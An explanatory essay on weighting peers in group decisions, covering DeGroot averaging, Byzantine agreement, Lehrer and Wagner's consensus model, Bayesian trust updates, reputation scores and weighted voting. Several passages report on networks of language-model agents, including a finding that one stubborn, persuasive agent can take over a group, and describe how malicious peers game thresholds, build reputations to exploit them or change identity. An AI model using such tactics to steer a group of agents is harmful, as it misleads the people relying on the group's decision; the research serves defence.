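# Weighting peers by trust in group decisions when their moral conduct is uncertain

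## How a group combines views, and why weights matter

Members of a group that has to act together often start with different answers. For example, experts on a panel may disagree about a risk, or sensors in a building may report different temperatures. The consensus problem is how the members can reach one value or decision by exchanging messages, and a consensus protocol is the rule they follow to do this. The members are called agents. An agent is anything that holds a view or takes actions in the group, such as a person, a robot, a program or a language model. An agent's peers are the other agents whose views it may take into account.

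Most protocols involve choosing a weight for each peer, which is the share of influence an agent gives that peer. Equal weights are reasonable if all peers are equally well informed and honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. They are much harder to defend when some peer may be careless, broken or working against the group and its messages look like everyone else's. Statisticians, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists have all studied what an agent should do in that case.

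### Averaging with weights

The best-known protocol comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot. In the model of DeGroot (1974), each agent replaces its value in every round with a weighted average of its own value and its peers' values:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's value in round t, and w_ij is the weight that i puts on j. The weights form a table, the weight matrix, with one row per agent, and each row sums to one.

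Suppose a group has three agents. A starts at 10, B starts at 20, and C starts at 100 and stays there because it gives all its weight to itself. A and B each give a weight of 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C. In the first round, A and B both move to 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 32. They move to 45.6 in the second round and about 56.5 in the third. Each further round removes a fifth of their remaining distance to C, so they pass 90 in the tenth round and converge to 100.

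If A and B trust C less but still give C some weight, they reach the same final view, only more slowly. Suppose they cut C's weight to 0.01 and share the rest equally. They move to just 15.85 in the first round, but they are at about 69 after 100 rounds and above 99 after 500. The outcome changes only if they give C zero weight and so ignore C's messages altogether. With weights of 0.5 on themselves and on each other, they then settle at 15.

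The example is an instance of a general result. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) recounts from earlier work on flocking that a single node that never changes its value draws all the averaging nodes to that value. This is welcome if the node is a legitimate leader but a serious weakness if it is an intruder.

When nobody is that stubborn, influence spreads more evenly. *The DeGroot Learning Model*, lecture notes by the economist Alexander Wolitzky (2022), gives the standard conditions for agreement. Every agent must be able to influence every other through some chain of positive weights, and the pattern of weights must not force values to cycle. One agent with some weight on itself is enough to prevent cycling. The group then always converges on a single value, a weighted average of the starting values. An agent's share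 in that average is its long-run influence, which equals the sum of its listeners' long-run influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the agent.

In Wolitzky's example, agent 1 gives a third of its weight to each of the three agents, agent 2 splits its weight equally between itself and agent 1, and agent 3 gives three quarters to itself and a quarter to agent 2. Their long-run influences are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11, so if agent 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, everyone ends at 3/11. Agent 1 has the least influence, even though it gets half of agent 2's weight, because it gives so little weight to its own view. Zero weights can also split a group into separate subgroups that each settle on their own value, which matters for Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's philosophical model of rational consensus.

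A group can agree on a wrong answer. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied large groups of agents who repeatedly average one another's estimates, each starting with an independent and noisy but unbiased estimate. Such a group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero as the group grows. Golub and Jackson also note that the model is rigid, because the agents never adjust their weights. A and B would give C the same weight even after watching C repeat 100 for a thousand rounds.

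Language models follow DeGroot's averaging rule only partly. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had networks of 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. They told the agents how much weight to put on themselves and their neighbours. The agents usually converged, at about the speed the weight matrix implies. But when Yazici and colleagues sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the rule predicted the right category 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The groups tended to drift against bitcoin and towards veganism, largely regardless of where they started.

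Not all newer models fix this. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), groups with no stubborn members and an average starting opinion of 0.50 settled at 0.50 with gpt-5.4 but at 0.15 with claude-sonnet-4-6. Each model misread its peers' stances in a characteristic direction, and these errors accumulated. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single exchanges in eight small open models and found some in which an agent moved away from its peer's value. This amounts to a negative weight, which DeGroot's matrix does not allow.

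The evidence on stubborn agents like C is also mixed. In Dhayalkar's simulations, they mostly prevented agreement rather than taking over the group. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that one stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group of language models, and that lowering the others' trust in it helps prevent this. The three-agent example therefore shows a real risk in such groups, but it does not reliably predict where any particular group will end up.

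### Agents that may do anything

A and B could protect themselves without judging C. Zhang and Sundaram analyse a rule for agents that expect at most f malicious peers, meaning peers that break the protocol on purpose. Before averaging, each agent discards up to f of the highest values above its own and up to f of the lowest values below it. With f = 1, A discards C's 100 and averages its own value with B's. B discards both C's 100 and A's 10, so it stays at 20. A's value rises to 20, and the two agree within the range of their honest starting values, although B ignores A, an honest peer, throughout.

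A simpler rule is to ignore anyone whose value lies more than a fixed distance from one's own. Zhang and Sundaram point out that a malicious node can exploit this rule by waiting until the others have converged and then changing its value slowly, always staying just inside the threshold.

Now suppose C reports 10 to A and 20 to B. Under the discarding rule, A throws out B's 20 and B throws out A's 10, so the two never agree. An agent like C, which may behave in any way at all through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine agent. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commanding general sends an order to lieutenants and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

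Three generals cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden (2021) explains in his lecture notes that an honest node may be able to tell that one of the others is Byzantine, but not which one, because either could be framing the other. Lieutenant 1 has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat, so a traitorous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

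A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on what it heard, and everyone follows the majority. The others outvote a lying lieutenant, and if the commander lies, the lieutenants still compare the same set of reports and so reach the same decision. More generally, Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be traitors. The same limit holds even if the generals need only approximate agreement.

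The one-third limit applies to unauthenticated agreement, in which an agent can lie freely about what another agent told it. The matching protocol also needs every message to arrive intact, every receiver to know who sent it, and missing messages to be detectable. If agents can use unforgeable signatures, Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is possible with any number of traitors, because two conflicting orders signed by the commander expose the commander. But under partial synchrony, where messages may be delayed for an unknown period before the network stabilizes, the one-third limit applies even with signatures, as the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2021) explains.

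The generals can all reach one another directly, but many networks are sparser and face a further limit. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that agreement is possible if and only if the faulty agents number less than a third of the total and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal cuts the network into separate parts. If t agents are faulty, a sender needs 2t + 1 separate routes to a receiver, so that the t + 1 unaltered copies of a message outnumber the t that faulty relays may have altered. Ten agents who are all directly linked can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members, while ten agents in a ring cannot tolerate any, because a ring has a connectivity of only 2.

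Dolev's result assumes that agents know who belongs to the network, can tell which neighbour delivered a message, and can rely on an upper bound on delays between reliable agents. They also need a bound on the number of faulty agents. They do not need to identify the faulty ones, which Dolev thinks is impossible in most cases. If one agent's message to you conflicts with what everyone else reports, you and that agent could still be the only reliable ones in the system.

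These limits hold for agents that can check only the content and routing of messages. An agent with other evidence about its peers may do better. For example, robots that test their neighbours' radio signals exceed the half-connectivity limit, but they exclude peers based on noisy evidence.

### Being right and meaning well

Evidence about a peer can bear on two different qualities, reliability and good intent. Reliability is how often its statements are right or its work correct, whatever its motives. Good intent is its disposition to follow the shared rules even when breaking them would benefit it. C might equally be a saboteur or a thermometer with a broken probe, and the same arithmetic pulls A and B to 100 in either case.

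Engineers often don't need to distinguish malicious peers from malfunctioning ones. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, put both in a single class, since neither reliably follows the update rule. But the distinction matters when a group uses past behaviour to set weights. Suppose an honest forecaster is right 80 times in 100, while a malicious one is right 98 times and lies on the two questions where lying benefits them. Any trust score (a number that summarises current belief about a peer) that counts correct answers will rank the liar higher. The group can deal with the honest forecaster's errors by lowering that forecaster's weight, and perhaps by correcting the errors if they lean one way. The liar's error rate is a poor guide to what weight to assign, because the next lie will come when the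 liar stands to gain from it, not at a steady rate of two per hundred.

### What a single act reveals

So how far should one act change an agent's view of a peer's intent? Bayes' rule gives the answer, most conveniently in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability before the act that the peer is honest, divided by the probability that it is not. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the act. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the peer is honest, divided by the probability of the act if it is not.

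Some invented figures show how a good deed can be almost worthless as evidence of honesty. Suppose the prior odds that a peer is honest are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. The peer then files an accurate routine report. An honest peer does this 95 percent of the time, and a malicious one 90 percent of the time, since good routine work helps it avoid suspicion. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise only to 4.2 to 1 and the probability to 81 percent.

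Suppose instead that the peer alters the record of someone else's vote. Honest peers do this 1 percent of the time, by accident, and malicious ones 20 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the odds of honesty fall to 0.2 to 1, and the probability drops from 80 percent to about 17 percent. The peer would need 56 accurate reports to return to 80 percent, even if each counted as independent evidence, and a patient saboteur would be willing to supply them.

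An act, good or bad, tells the group more about a peer when honest and malicious peers do it at very different rates. If honest peers reply late 20 percent of the time and malicious ones 25 percent, a late reply only lowers the probability that a peer is honest from 80 percent to 76. A rare good deed can be very informative if a malicious peer would seldom make the sacrifice it requires. Confessing to a serious mistake might be ten times as probable from an honest peer, which would raise the odds of honesty from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1.

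The verdict also depends on numbers the agent may have wrong. If the prior odds of honesty had been 99 to 1, the altered record would still leave an 83 percent probability of honesty. If buggy software makes honest peers alter records 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the original prior odds of 4 to 1 fall only to even. This is one way that confusing poor reliability with bad intent does harm.

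Even with correct inputs, Bayes' rule gives a probability rather than a weight, so someone still has to decide whether a 17 percent chance of honesty is low enough to exclude a peer. About one in six such peers is honest, and giving an honest peer zero weight is a false exclusion. The harm depends on what that peer knew. If C was honest and the correct reading was 100, ignoring C leaves A and B agreeing on 15, which is 85 too low.

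## Lehrer and Wagner's model of rational consensus

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner used DeGroot's averaging rule to argue that people who respect one another's judgement, and understand what that respect commits them to, cannot rationally go on disagreeing. In *Consensus and Philosophical Issues*, Lehrer and Wagner (1981) propose the method for reaching agreement on probabilities, utilities (measures of how good an outcome would be) and weights, in politics and ethics as well as science.

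### Weights of respect

Each group member grades everyone, including themselves, on the question at hand, then divides each grade by the total so that the resulting weights sum to one. Martini (2011), in *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees*, gives an example with three weather forecasters who put the probability of rain at 0.7, 0.85 and 0.4. The first forecaster grades the three of them 1, 0.1 and 0.8, which gives weights of about 0.53, 0.05 and 0.42. The second grades them 0.5, 1 and 0.9, and the third 0.5, 0.3 and 1. After one round of weighted averaging, their forecasts are about 0.58, 0.65 and 0.56. Further rounds bring all three to 0.58.

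The plain average of the three forecasts is 0.65. The forecasters could broadcast that figure without any of them believing it, which would be a compromise. Lehrer and Wagner want a consensus, in which each forecaster adopts 0.58 as their own view.

According to Lehrer and Wagner, as quoted by Martini, a group is sure to reach consensus if a chain of positive respect runs from each member to every other and at least one member gives themselves some weight. This is the standard condition for DeGroot's model. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, gives a weaker condition that is also sufficient, which requires only a chain from each member to one particular member who gives themselves some weight. Everyone's starting opinion has some influence on the result under the stricter condition, but some members' opinions may have no influence under Bradley's.

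Lehrer and Wagner say much less about where the grades should come from. For weather forecasters, they discuss a verification score, the average squared gap between past forecasts and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Where there is no such record, they call the choice of weights subjective. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, think this leaves the theory incomplete. They argue that unless a weight has a definite meaning, nobody can show that multiplying opinions by weights and adding the results is the right way to combine them.

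### Does respect require agreement?

Lehrer's main argument is about consistency. If you give a colleague's opinion some weight but keep your own opinion unchanged after learning that the colleague disagrees, you are treating that weight as zero. To be consistent, you must move towards the colleague's opinion. The same reasoning applies to any disagreement that remains, so a group that keeps moving ends in agreement. Lehrer concludes, in Kelly's (2006) summary, that people who share the same information and have even minimal respect for each other cannot rationally disagree.

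The first step, that you should change your opinion at all when a peer disagrees, is the most plausible. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that if you never need to change it, then either a peer's disagreement is no evidence at all or you may sometimes ignore evidence, and that neither position is defensible. Kelly disagrees. As Martini and colleagues describe this view, disagreement with an equally able peer does not oblige you to change your mind unless you have independent evidence that you are the one who is wrong.

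Even if you have to change something, Martini and colleagues point out that you can lower the weight you give a peer instead of changing your opinion. If a trusted forecaster tells you that it is raining inside the studio, you will probably trust the forecaster less rather than believe it. They also object that the charge of inconsistency applies only to people who have already accepted the model. Someone who refuses to average ends up with the same number as someone who averages but gives everyone else zero weight, though their reasons may differ.

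How much people respect each other also doesn't determine how they should revise their values. Suppose two people respect each other equally and hold the values 10 and 90. The ordinary and geometric averages both treat the two people alike, but the ordinary average is 50 and the geometric average, the square root of 10 × 90, is 30.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, have a formal reply for probabilities. Suppose a group is assigning probabilities to three or more possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Weighted averaging is then the only method that meets two conditions:

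- If every member gives a possibility zero probability, so does the group.
- The group's probability for a possibility depends only on the members' probabilities for that same possibility.

An example of Bradley's shows that the second condition is the weak point. One person has seen that A is true, another has seen that B is true, and each gives a probability of 0.3 to A and B both being true. Each knows that the other has checked. Once they share what they know, both should be certain of A and B, but no weighted average of 0.3 and 0.3 equals 1. The information they needed was in their probabilities for the other combinations, since the second person, for instance, had ruled out every case in which B was false.

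The philosopher Robert Laddaga raised the related difficulty that averaging can link events which every member considers independent. Suppose two people agree that rain and a train strike are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.2, and so gives 0.04 to both happening together. The other gives each 0.8, and so gives 0.64 to both. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both, but two independent events with a probability of 0.5 each have only a 0.25 probability of happening together. The group now treats a strike as a sign of rain, although neither member does.

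Lehrer and Wagner answer that any method that meets their two conditions and always preserves independence must copy one member's probabilities every time. They would rather give up independence than accept such a dictator. They say independence is often an accident of the numbers, as when someone's odds on a set of racehorses happen to make two combined bets independent, but they concede that it matters in other cases, such as repeated trials. This is a fair defence of averaging as a convenient rule, but it doesn't show that someone who declines to average is irrational.

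The last step, repetition, is the weakest part of the argument. Martini and colleagues object that taking your peers' opinions into account again with the same weights counts the same evidence twice. A colleague's shift from 0.85 to 0.65 is evidence of how open the colleague is to influence, but apparently not of whether it will rain. Bradley sees one way the shift could be more informative. If Bob knows whether Cara is reliable, and you see Bob adopt Cara's view, you learn something about Cara. But then you should raise Cara's weight, and the basic model keeps the weights fixed.

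Lehrer and Wagner also have an extended version, in which each round stands for a different kind of expertise. The first set of weights covers skill at forecasting, the second covers skill at judging forecasters, and so on. Suppose you give yourself a weight of 0.4 and Bob 0.6 as judges of forecasters. You give Cara 0.1 as a forecaster, while Bob gives her 0.7. Your combined weight for Cara is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46.

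That seems a sensible way to defer to someone who knows whom to trust, but the series has to continue to skill at judging the judges of forecasters, and so on. Martini and colleagues doubt that anyone can form opinions about these higher levels. They add that people judge less well at each successive level, so the higher levels should count for less.

A respected peer's disagreement is usually a reason to revise one's opinion somewhat, but not to keep revising it until everyone agrees. Martini reports that Wagner had come, many years later, to see the model as an advanced way of combining opinions rather than an account of how people should revise them.

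### Zero weights and who decides

Even a group that accepts the whole argument can fail to agree if some members give others zero weight. Suppose a committee must estimate what percentage of a town's water pipes need replacing. Ana says 10, Ben 20, Carla 80 and Dev 90. If each member gives all four estimates equal weight, they agree on 50 after one round.

Now suppose Ana and Ben suspect that a pipe manufacturer is paying Carla and Dev, while Carla and Dev think the other two would lie to keep taxes down. Each person gives the other pair zero weight and splits their weight equally between themselves and their partner. Ana and Ben settle at 15, Carla and Dev settle at 85, and further rounds change nothing.

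As in the three-agent example, the disagreement lasts only if the weights between the pairs are exactly zero. If each member gave the opposing pair a total weight of 0.02, all four would converge on 50, although they would need just over 100 rounds to come within a point of each other. This sensitivity to small weights is awkward for a theory of rational consensus, because nobody can grade a colleague's expertise to the nearest hundredth.

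The exclusion may also be one-sided. Suppose Ana and Ben still ignore the others, but Carla and Dev each give 0.1 to Ana, 0.1 to Ben and 0.4 to each member of their own pair. Ana and Ben stay at 15 after the first round and pull the others toward that value, as the stubborn agent C did. Carla and Dev move to 71, then to 59.8, and are below 16 after 20 rounds. Everyone converges to 15, so Ana and Ben determine the consensus. Chains of respect run from Carla and Dev to Ana and Ben but not back, which satisfies Bradley's condition but not the stricter one.

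Milder distrust has a similar but weaker effect. If Ana and Ben each give the other pair a total weight of 0.02, while Carla and Dev each give them 0.2, Ana and Ben have ten times as much influence as Carla and Dev, and the committee settles at about 21. In this model, people therefore gain influence by giving others less weight than they receive from them.

In a passage that Martini quotes from their 1981 book, Lehrer and Wagner say it is unacceptable to treat weights as disinterested information if they represent "an egoistic attempt to manipulate social decision making". But a zero that Ana enters out of honest doubt looks the same as one she enters to get her way.

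If 12 percent of the pipes need replacing, Ana and Ben have protected the committee from a bad estimate. If the true figure is 85 percent, they have falsely excluded Carla and Dev. One-sided exclusion is then worse than mutual exclusion, because Carla and Dev give up the right answer instead of keeping it.

What would justify a zero? Bradley works this out by comparing averaging with Bayes' rule. With two people, the weight you give a peer is the distance you move divided by the distance between you:

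weight = (your new probability − your old one) / (the peer's probability − your old one)

If you assign a claim a probability of 0.5, hear a peer assign it 0.9, and move to 0.6, you give the peer a weight of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A weight of zero means the report doesn't change your probability. By Bayes' rule, that is right only if you were equally likely to hear the report whether or not the claim was true.

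A weight of zero suits a peer whose reports carry no information about the truth, or one whose bias you cannot estimate at all. Many untrustworthy people fit neither description. If Carla always adds 30 points to her estimates, Ana can subtract 30 and use the result. If Carla reliably reports the opposite of what she finds, her reports are very informative once Ana knows to reverse them. Bradley notes that a biased peer may call for a negative weight, which the model does not allow.

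Lehrer later proposed a way to limit the damage from zero weights when people block agreement because they fear being co-opted in a negotiation. He added a mediator who receives a standard positive weight from everyone and gives some weight to everyone. Suppose each of the four committee members gives a mediator 0.1 and splits the rest within their own pair. If the mediator starts at 50 and weights the four equally, everyone converges on 50. If the mediator instead gives Ana and Ben 0.4 each and Carla and Dev 0.1 each, everyone ends at about 31. The committee reaches consensus in both cases, but the mediator now decides whom to trust.

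Another approach is to stop people from choosing their weights. Martini describes a method that Regan, Colyvan and Markovchick-Nicholls designed for choosing which urban open spaces to conserve in California. They used a formula partly because members might manipulate weights they chose themselves, and partly because grading colleagues could cause ill feeling. The formula gives each peer a weight proportional to one minus the distance between the two opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana, whose opinion of 10 becomes 0.1 on this scale, would give about 0.42 to herself, 0.375 to Ben, 0.125 to Carla and 0.08 to Dev. Only people at opposite ends of the scale would give each other zero weight, and the four would again converge on 50. However, because the weights depend on closeness rather than accuracy, a dishonest peer who wanted influence over Ana would only need to report an opinion near 10.

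### What averaging is good for

Followers of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas have a more basic objection. They think people should settle disputes by argument, not by how much they respect one another. If averaging replaces the stage of a discussion at which people argue about their standards of argument, they argue, it throws away information and the participants have no reason to feel bound by the result. If it begins only after people have run out of arguments, they say, the participants still have no reason to average their opinions, because they could just as well regard the question as open until they learn more.

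Lehrer and Wagner can answer the first half, because in their 1983 paper the members give their probabilities only "after thorough discussion". The second half is harder, and the best practical reply is that the town has to set its pipe budget whether or not the question is open. Martini and colleagues similarly warn that a group whose members all give each other zero weight will never decide anything. But this supports only a compromise, since the committee can budget for 50 percent while Ana goes on believing 10 and Dev 90. If new evidence turns up next year, the committee may be better off because they kept their views.

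Martini and colleagues think repeated averaging makes more sense when there is no fact to get right, as when you and a friend are choosing a restaurant. The weight you give your friend can then express how much you care about satisfying them. This gives the weight a clear meaning, and averaging follows naturally from it. Repeating the averaging is also easier to defend. You still want to agree after the first round, and if your friend has hardly moved, you have learned that the choice matters more to them than to you.

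The same feature lets a stubborn friend win. If you split your weight equally between yourself and your friend, while your friend keeps 0.9 and gives you 0.1, your friend ends up with five sixths of the influence. Martini and colleagues accept this. They compare a vegan with very strong preferences to one who won't compromise, and argue that an observer couldn't tell them apart and that friends would accommodate either, so long as no fundamental values conflict. That seems right among friends, but it is less convincing on a committee, where a member who cares very little could win by pretending to care a lot.

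### Bad character on factual and moral questions

Ana and Ben doubted Carla's honesty but not her engineering skill. On a question of fact, that doubt justifies a low weight only if the suspected dishonesty would make her estimate a less reliable guide to the state of the pipes. If a manufacturer is paying her to inflate her figures by some unknown amount, a weight near zero may be right. If she cheats on her taxes, her estimate could still be as good as anyone's, and she deserves more weight than an honest colleague with no experience of water mains. The committee might still want to punish her for the taxes, but ignoring her estimate would lead to a worse decision about the pipes.

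Such impressions may also be unreliable. Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgement which found that people with a higher reputation for expertise usually do not perform better. If groups are that poor at recognising competence, they should be careful about inferring it from character.

Suppose the committee then turns to a moral question, such as whether to repair the poorest streets first. If such questions have true answers, the weights should still follow reliability, but in moral judgement. Bradley allows that some people have authority about values because they judge them well. Carla's conduct is probably better evidence about her moral judgement than about her engineering judgement, since someone who has cheated poor tenants may not see what makes that wrong, or may not care. The evidence is still imperfect, because people often know what they ought to do and don't do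 it, so someone who cheats can still give sound advice about cheating.

If moral questions have no true answers, a weight can't measure a peer's reliability. Martini and colleagues suggest that it could instead measure how far a peer shares your values, or how much you care about satisfying that peer. On either reading, bad conduct could lower Carla's weight without implying that she is mistaken. But then the committee is deciding whose interests count, which needs a separate moral justification, particularly if Carla lives on one of the streets in question.

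Many real decisions involve both kinds of question, and Martini and colleagues recommend separating them where possible. Carla's opinion might then get little weight on how many pipes need replacing and full weight on which streets should come first.

Whichever view of morality is right, weighting peers by their moral conduct risks circularity when the group is divided over the moral question used to judge that conduct. Suppose the committee disagrees about whether an official may lie to protect a colleague. Ana thinks it is always wrong, regards anyone who permits it as dishonest, and gives them zero weight. Everyone she listens to will then agree with her, so she will learn nothing from their agreement about whether she is right. To justify the exclusion, she would need evidence that doesn't depend on her answer, such as a record of lies that both sides would condemn.

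## Reputation scores built from a record of good and bad acts

Lehrer and Wagner mostly leave the choice of weights to the people who assign them. A reputation system instead calculates a trust score from each peer's past behaviour. Online auction sites were the first websites to use such scores, because their buyers had to decide whether to send money to strangers. Marketplaces for AI agents now have the same problem.

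### Counting good and bad acts

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from the assumption that a peer behaves well with some unknown probability. Before any evidence comes in, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which is a uniform prior. After r good acts and s bad ones, the plausibility of a probability q is proportional to q^r × (1 − q)^s. This curve is a beta distribution, and its mean serves as the trust score:

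score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A peer with no record scores 0.5. A peer with 8 good acts and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. This is slightly below the observed 80 percent because the prior counts as one extra good act and one extra bad one. The counts can be fractional. A half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to each, and an expensive sale can count for more than a cheap one. Language-model negotiators have used the same rule to look for a saboteur.

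The prior matters most when the record is short. A peer with 1 good act out of 1 has a perfect record, but few people would trust it more than a peer with 80 good acts out of 100. The second peer has the higher beta score, 0.79 compared with 0.67.

Even so, the two scores differ less than the amounts of evidence behind them. *TRAVOS*, a trust model for software agents (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), adds a measure of confidence, the probability that the peer's true rate of good behaviour lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 27 percent for the peer with one act and 99 percent for the peer with a hundred.

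A system that excludes peers too early will lose many honest ones. Suppose it gives zero weight to anyone who scores below 0.5, and an honest peer does good work 80 percent of the time. The peer's first job has a one in five chance of going badly, which would give it a score of 0.33. If nobody deals with the peer after that, its record never grows and the peer stays excluded.

### Forgetting old behaviour

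ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the basic beta model assumes a peer's probability of behaving well never changes. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new rating, the system multiplies the old counts by this factor. With a factor of 1 the system forgets nothing, and with a factor of 0 it keeps only the latest rating.

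Suppose a peer behaves well 50 times and then badly 5 times. Without forgetting, its score drops only from 0.98 to 0.89. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it drops from 0.92 to 0.57, so the group notices the change much sooner.

Forgetting has two drawbacks. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good acts counts as only ten, so no peer can score above 0.92. The system also forgets bad acts, so the peer in the example can get back to 0.80 with just ten more good acts.

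### Reports from third parties

An agent that has never dealt with a peer can ask others about it. The simplest method is to add up everyone's counts, but this works only if the peer treats everyone alike and the reporters tell the truth. Jøsang and Ismail therefore discount each report according to the reporter's own reputation. But this reputation comes from how the reporter trades, and a reliable seller might still lie about a competitor.

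TRAVOS looks at how accurate the reporter's earlier reports turned out to be. Suppose Ben tells Ana that a supplier has delivered on time 90 times and late 10 times, which gives a beta score of 0.89. Ana looks up the earlier occasions when Ben's reports gave a score between 0.8 and 1, and counts how often those suppliers then delivered to her on time. From these counts, TRAVOS calculates the probability that the true rate for such suppliers really lies between 0.8 and 1. It then pulls Ben's report towards the uniform prior, and the lower this probability is, the harder it pulls:

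- If 19 of 20 deliveries were on time, the probability is 0.94, and Ben's report counts as about 46 good acts and 6 bad ones.
- If Ana has no history with Ben, the probability is 0.2, and his 100 observations count as about 0.9 good acts and 0.4 bad ones.
- If 6 of 10 deliveries were late, the probability is about 0.002, and the report has almost no effect.

The method shrinks large counts especially hard, so Ben can't gain much influence by inventing thousands of deliveries.

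Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 reporters. They compared it with a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the average, a method that works only if most reporters are honest. When half or all of the reporters lied, TRAVOS's estimates were at least as accurate as the beta system's, and they improved as the agent gained experience with the reporters. But when every reporter lied, both systems did worse than an agent that assumed 0.5 for everyone. With half the reporters lying and only ten past interactions with each, TRAVOS was also less accurate than an agent relying only on its own experience, though this problem disappeared after 20 interactions.

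### From a trust score to a vote

A trust score is not yet a weight. Suppose a group has to answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each peer votes correctly with probability p, whichever answer is right. A yes vote is then p/(1 − p) times as probable if the answer is yes as it is if the answer is no. This is the vote's likelihood ratio. If the votes are independent, the group can multiply their likelihood ratios together or, equivalently, add up their logarithms. Each vote should therefore have this weight:

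weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. If the votes are independent and the group knows each p, no other rule is right more often. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recounts this result from earlier work. The weights don't have to sum to one, as DeGroot's do, because only their relative sizes matter.

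The weight is 2.20 for a peer who is right 90 percent of the time, 1.39 at 80 percent and 0.41 at 60 percent. One 90 percent voter therefore outweighs five 60 percent voters combined, but not six. Using raw success rates in this formula is dangerous because a peer with one correct vote out of one would have p = 1 and an infinite weight, so it would overrule everyone else. With the beta score of 0.67, its weight is 0.69.

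The weight is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below that. A peer who is right only 20 percent of the time has a weight of −1.39, so the group should count its yes as a no. A consistent liar is as informative as an equally consistent truth-teller. As in Bradley's analysis of averaging, a weight of zero suits a peer whose vote carries no information, such as one who tosses a coin or always votes yes.

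In practice, many systems ignore peers with p below 0.5 instead of reversing their votes. Bai and colleagues explain that a malicious peer who expects a reversal can start voting correctly. Suppose the right answer is yes, and the other votes favour it by a total weight of 1.0. If the group reverses a known liar's vote and gives it a weight of 1.39, the liar can vote yes and swing the total to 0.39 in favour of no. If the group gives the vote zero weight, the liar can't change the result.

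Cutting a peer's weight to zero, rather than making it negative, discards useful information whenever the peer isn't adapting. If an honest peer has misread the question and answers it backwards, a negative weight would make those answers very helpful. A group that knows a peer is confused in this way doesn't need the precaution of a zero weight.

### Good conduct is not the same as voting correctly

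A reputation score estimates how often a peer keeps promises, while p in the formula is the probability that the peer votes correctly on the question at hand. A courier who kept 8 promises and broke 2 has a score of 0.75, which would give a weight of 1.10 if used as p. But if the group is voting on whether a bridge is safe and the courier knows nothing about bridges, p is 0.5 and the right weight is zero.

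The record may also come from situations in which honesty was cheap, as with the malicious forecaster who lied only when it paid.

Even accurate scores mislead if the votes aren't independent. Three peers who are each right 80 percent of the time have a combined weight of 4.16, or odds of 64 to 1. If two of them copy the third, they add no evidence, and the odds should be only 4 to 1.

Ordinary estimation errors are less worrying. Bai and colleagues show that if the estimates of p are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), the group will be right as often as it expects and only slightly less often than a group that knows every p exactly. A particular mistake can still lower accuracy considerably. Suppose three peers are right 60, 60 and 90 percent of the time. With correct weights, the third peer decides every question and the group is right 90 percent of the time. If the group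 instead estimates 80, 60 and 80 percent, the first two can outvote the third, and the group's accuracy falls to about 79 percent.

The result for unbiased estimates gives little reassurance when a peer manipulates its record, because the manipulation biases the estimate upward.

### Ways to cheat a reputation system

The simplest attack is to build a good reputation and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Giving expensive sales more weight makes this preparation costlier, but it doesn't help if the fraudsters invent expensive sales to each other.

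A peer with a bad reputation can also return under a new identity, an attack known as whitewashing. A peer with 2 good acts and 8 bad ones has a score of 0.25, but a new identity starts at 0.5. Giving newcomers a lower starting score would remove the benefit, but it would also penalise every honest newcomer. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can change identity.

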